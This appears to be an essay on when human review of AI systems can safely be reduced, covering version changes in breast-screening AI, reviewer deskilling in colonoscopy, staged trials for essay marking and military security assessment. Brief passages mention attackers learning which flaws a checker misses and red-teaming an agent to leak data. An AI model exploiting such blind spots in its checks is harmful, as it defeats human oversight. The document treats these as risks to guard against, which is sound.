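A new version can be better on average but worse on some cases. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran two versions of a commercial breast-screening system on 117,709 past examinations. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5 percent of the 737 cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1 percent, yet 11 of those cancers lost the highest score. Among 200 cancers that doctors had diagnosed between screenings, 24 lost the highest score and 23 gained it. A hospital that looked only at the totals would have missed these changes. Sunkavalli's essay markers also shifted in severity between versions.

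An exam board can restart review for a new version of its AI marker without going back to full review for a year. It can keep an archive of essays with agreed marks and run each new version on it before use. If the new version changes 150 marks out of 3,000, examiners can look closely at those 150. This works only if the archive stays secret and still resembles what students write.

A new task needs new evidence because a machine that marks persuasive essays well may mark stories badly. So does a new population, such as students from another state or users who enter data in another language. Littlewood and Strigini likewise noted that the reliability of one operating system differs greatly from site to site. Williamson wants separate evidence for each qualification, and more of it when the stakes are higher or the machine has more influence on the result.

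Random testing cannot measure what an attacker will do. A checker that misses one flaw in 1,000 has a good record on ordinary code, but an attacker who learns which flaw it misses can use that flaw every time. The count should therefore restart when students start sharing a way to fool the marking engine or attackers start using a new technique, even if the machine has not changed.

If the count restarted with each release, a program with weekly updates would never finish a six-month trial. It makes more sense to keep the count for the tool that checks the releases, and to restart it when that tool changes.

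### Whether reviewers keep their skill

People who seldom judge cases unaided may get worse at it. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel and AI can highlight them on the screen. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a study in which doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of examinations done without AI before their clinics adopted it, and in 22.4 percent of those done without it afterwards. The study had no comparison group, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall.

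A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 doctors carried out before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before they used AI and 27.2 percent after they stopped. For less experienced doctors the figures were 31.9 and 36.3 percent, but this rise disappeared once the analysis allowed for differences between the doctors, some of whom did few examinations in the last phase. The margins of error make a fall as large as the one in the other study unlikely, although the two studies measured slightly different things and 13 doctors is a small group.

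The risk of losing skill may be greater for examiners than for the doctors, who still examined every patient themselves. An examiner who used to mark 500 essays a year might mark only 50 under sampled review. There appears to be no comparable study of examiners or authorising officials. A loss of skill would also bias the evidence for reducing review, because the machine looks more accurate when reviewers overlook more of its errors. Marking essays without seeing the machine's mark gives reviewers practice, and testing them on essays with agreed marks would show whether their accuracy is falling.

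### A phased trial for military assessments

Carroll proposes phasing in a kind of military AI tool she calls a reciprocity agent. When a unit wants to use a system that another organisation has already approved, its staff currently have to request the earlier security assessments and copy them from separate databases. The agent would fetch the assessments, watch for new ones and pass any newly found weakness to the AI red team testing the unit's own system.

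Carroll would start with a trial on low-impact, unclassified systems to test the agent's accuracy and safeguards. If the benefits outweighed the risks, the government would extend it to higher levels of classification. She would permanently exclude nuclear command, control and communications. She worries most that an agent with access to weaknesses across the whole government would be an extremely valuable target. She suggests that a joint task force audit it, hide the names of systems and units, require manual checks before data leaves the system, and regularly try to trick the agent into leaking data.

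This combines gradual reduction with permanent exclusion, but Carroll does not say what results would show that the benefits outweigh the risks. Accuracy is the easier part to measure. If the agent fetched the right, current assessment 300 times in a row, its error rate would probably be below 1 percent. The trial would provide much less evidence about leaks, because a foreign intelligence service has little reason to attack a collection of low-impact systems but strong reason to attack a classified one. Expanding to classified systems would bring in a new adversary, so the restart rule would require new evidence.

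Carroll also suggests a separate "no list" of systems excluded from automatic reuse of approvals between the services. It could include nuclear command satellites, piloted next-generation fighters, nuclear submarines and old systems that nobody has modernised. Officials would have to argue for adding a system, which favours speed, but a dangerous system would stay off the list if its official were too busy to make the case.

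### Evidence from breast screening

A Swedish trial of 105,934 women is a good example of evidence for reducing human work. Two radiologists normally read each woman's breast images. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared this with a system in which AI assigned each examination to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas. Women were randomly assigned to one of the two systems. About 90 percent of examinations in the AI group went to one radiologist, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, and Sánchez reports that reading work fell by 44 percent.

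The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. Gommers and colleagues had decided beforehand to accept the AI system if they could rule out a rate more than 20 percent higher than in the other group. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the AI system narrowly met this criterion. It also detected more of the cancers, 80.5 percent compared with 73.8 percent, with no more false alarms.

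The trial supports reducing human reading but not ending it, because at least one radiologist still read every examination. It did not measure deaths from breast cancer. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI alone found about as many cancers as two radiologists, but radiologists also read all those images, so no woman depended on the AI alone.

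No trial of this kind exists for essay marking or software approval. An exam board could easily assign essays at random to different review arrangements, but no later event would reveal the correct mark in the way that a cancer diagnosis reveals a missed tumour. The board would have to rely on panels of examiners to decide the correct mark.

Software has a closer equivalent to interval cancers, since a serious flaw may be discovered after approval. But many flaws stay hidden or secret, and there are too few comparable systems. If AI-assisted and ordinary approval were equally good, showing this to within 20 percent would take about 940 discovered flaws, or 94,000 releases at one discovered flaw per 100 releases. About 175 interval cancers were enough in the Swedish trial only because the AI group did better than the other group.

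### Illustration: a state essay test

Suppose a state marks 400,000 essays a year on a six-point scale, and calls a mark a serious error if it is at least two points away from the mark three examiners agree on. The numbers below are invented, but the limits on errors come from the calculations above.

| Stage | Essays that people mark |
|---|---|
| Before live use | A test set of past essays |
| Year 1 | Every essay |
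| Year 2 | A random quarter, all zeros, all low-confidence marks and all marks next to the pass mark |
| Year 3 onwards | A random tenth, plus the same special cases |

Examiners never see the machine's mark before giving their own. To move to the next stage, the machine must make no more than 20 serious errors on 3,000 randomly chosen essays, and no more than 12 on 2,000 essays from each of five groups of students. Meeting either limit is evidence that the error rate is below 1 percent. A machine with a true error rate of 0.3 percent in every group would have about a 95 percent chance of passing all six tests, but at 0.5 percent it would usually fail at least one. If the machine failed for only one group, the state would keep full review for that group and reduce it for the others.

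To establish the error rate, panels of three would read these 13,000 essays, which makes 39,000 readings, about as many as the random tenth requires. The state would keep the random sample at a tenth or more, so examiners would probably discover a new fault after about 30 wrong marks, if they recognised the wrong marks they saw. Students could appeal to a person free of charge at every stage. A new version of the machine would have to pass the tests on archived essays before marking live ones, and a new type of question would start again at year 1.

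### Illustration: a military logistics application

Suppose an army office runs an unclassified application for ordering truck parts and releases a new version every month. The application has 300 security controls and inherits 240 of them from an authorised platform, which leaves 60 for an AI tool to assess. Sixty findings are too few for useful statistics, so the office pools them with the findings from 19 similar applications to get 1,200.

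For the first six months, assessors test all 1,200 controls without seeing the tool's findings. Suppose 30 controls do not work and the tool flags all of them. Only those 30 are evidence of how often the tool misses a failure, and with so few, its miss rate could still be as high as about 10 percent. The office therefore also plants 300 known faults in test copies of the applications. If the tool finds them all, it probably misses fewer than 1 percent of faults like those.

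Assessors then switch to reviewing everything the tool flags and a random third of the controls it passes. A tenth would be too small for a pool of this size, because the tool could miss about 30 failures before the sample was likely to include one. With a third, it could miss about eight. Independent testers attack the applications twice a year, looking for routes the tool does not cover.

The authorising official signs the authority to operate (ATO) throughout, as the law requires, but can approve a pipeline that lets routine updates through. An engineer approves every change to the table of which parts fit which vehicles. This check stays with a person permanently, because the wrong brake component could kill a crew and no security scan would detect the mistake.

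When the supplier updates the tool, the office tests it on the planted faults again before relying on it. When attackers adopt a new technique, the office adds faults of that kind. If the application starts to handle ammunition, full review resumes, the official decides whether it needs a new ATO, and safety engineers do a new hazard analysis.
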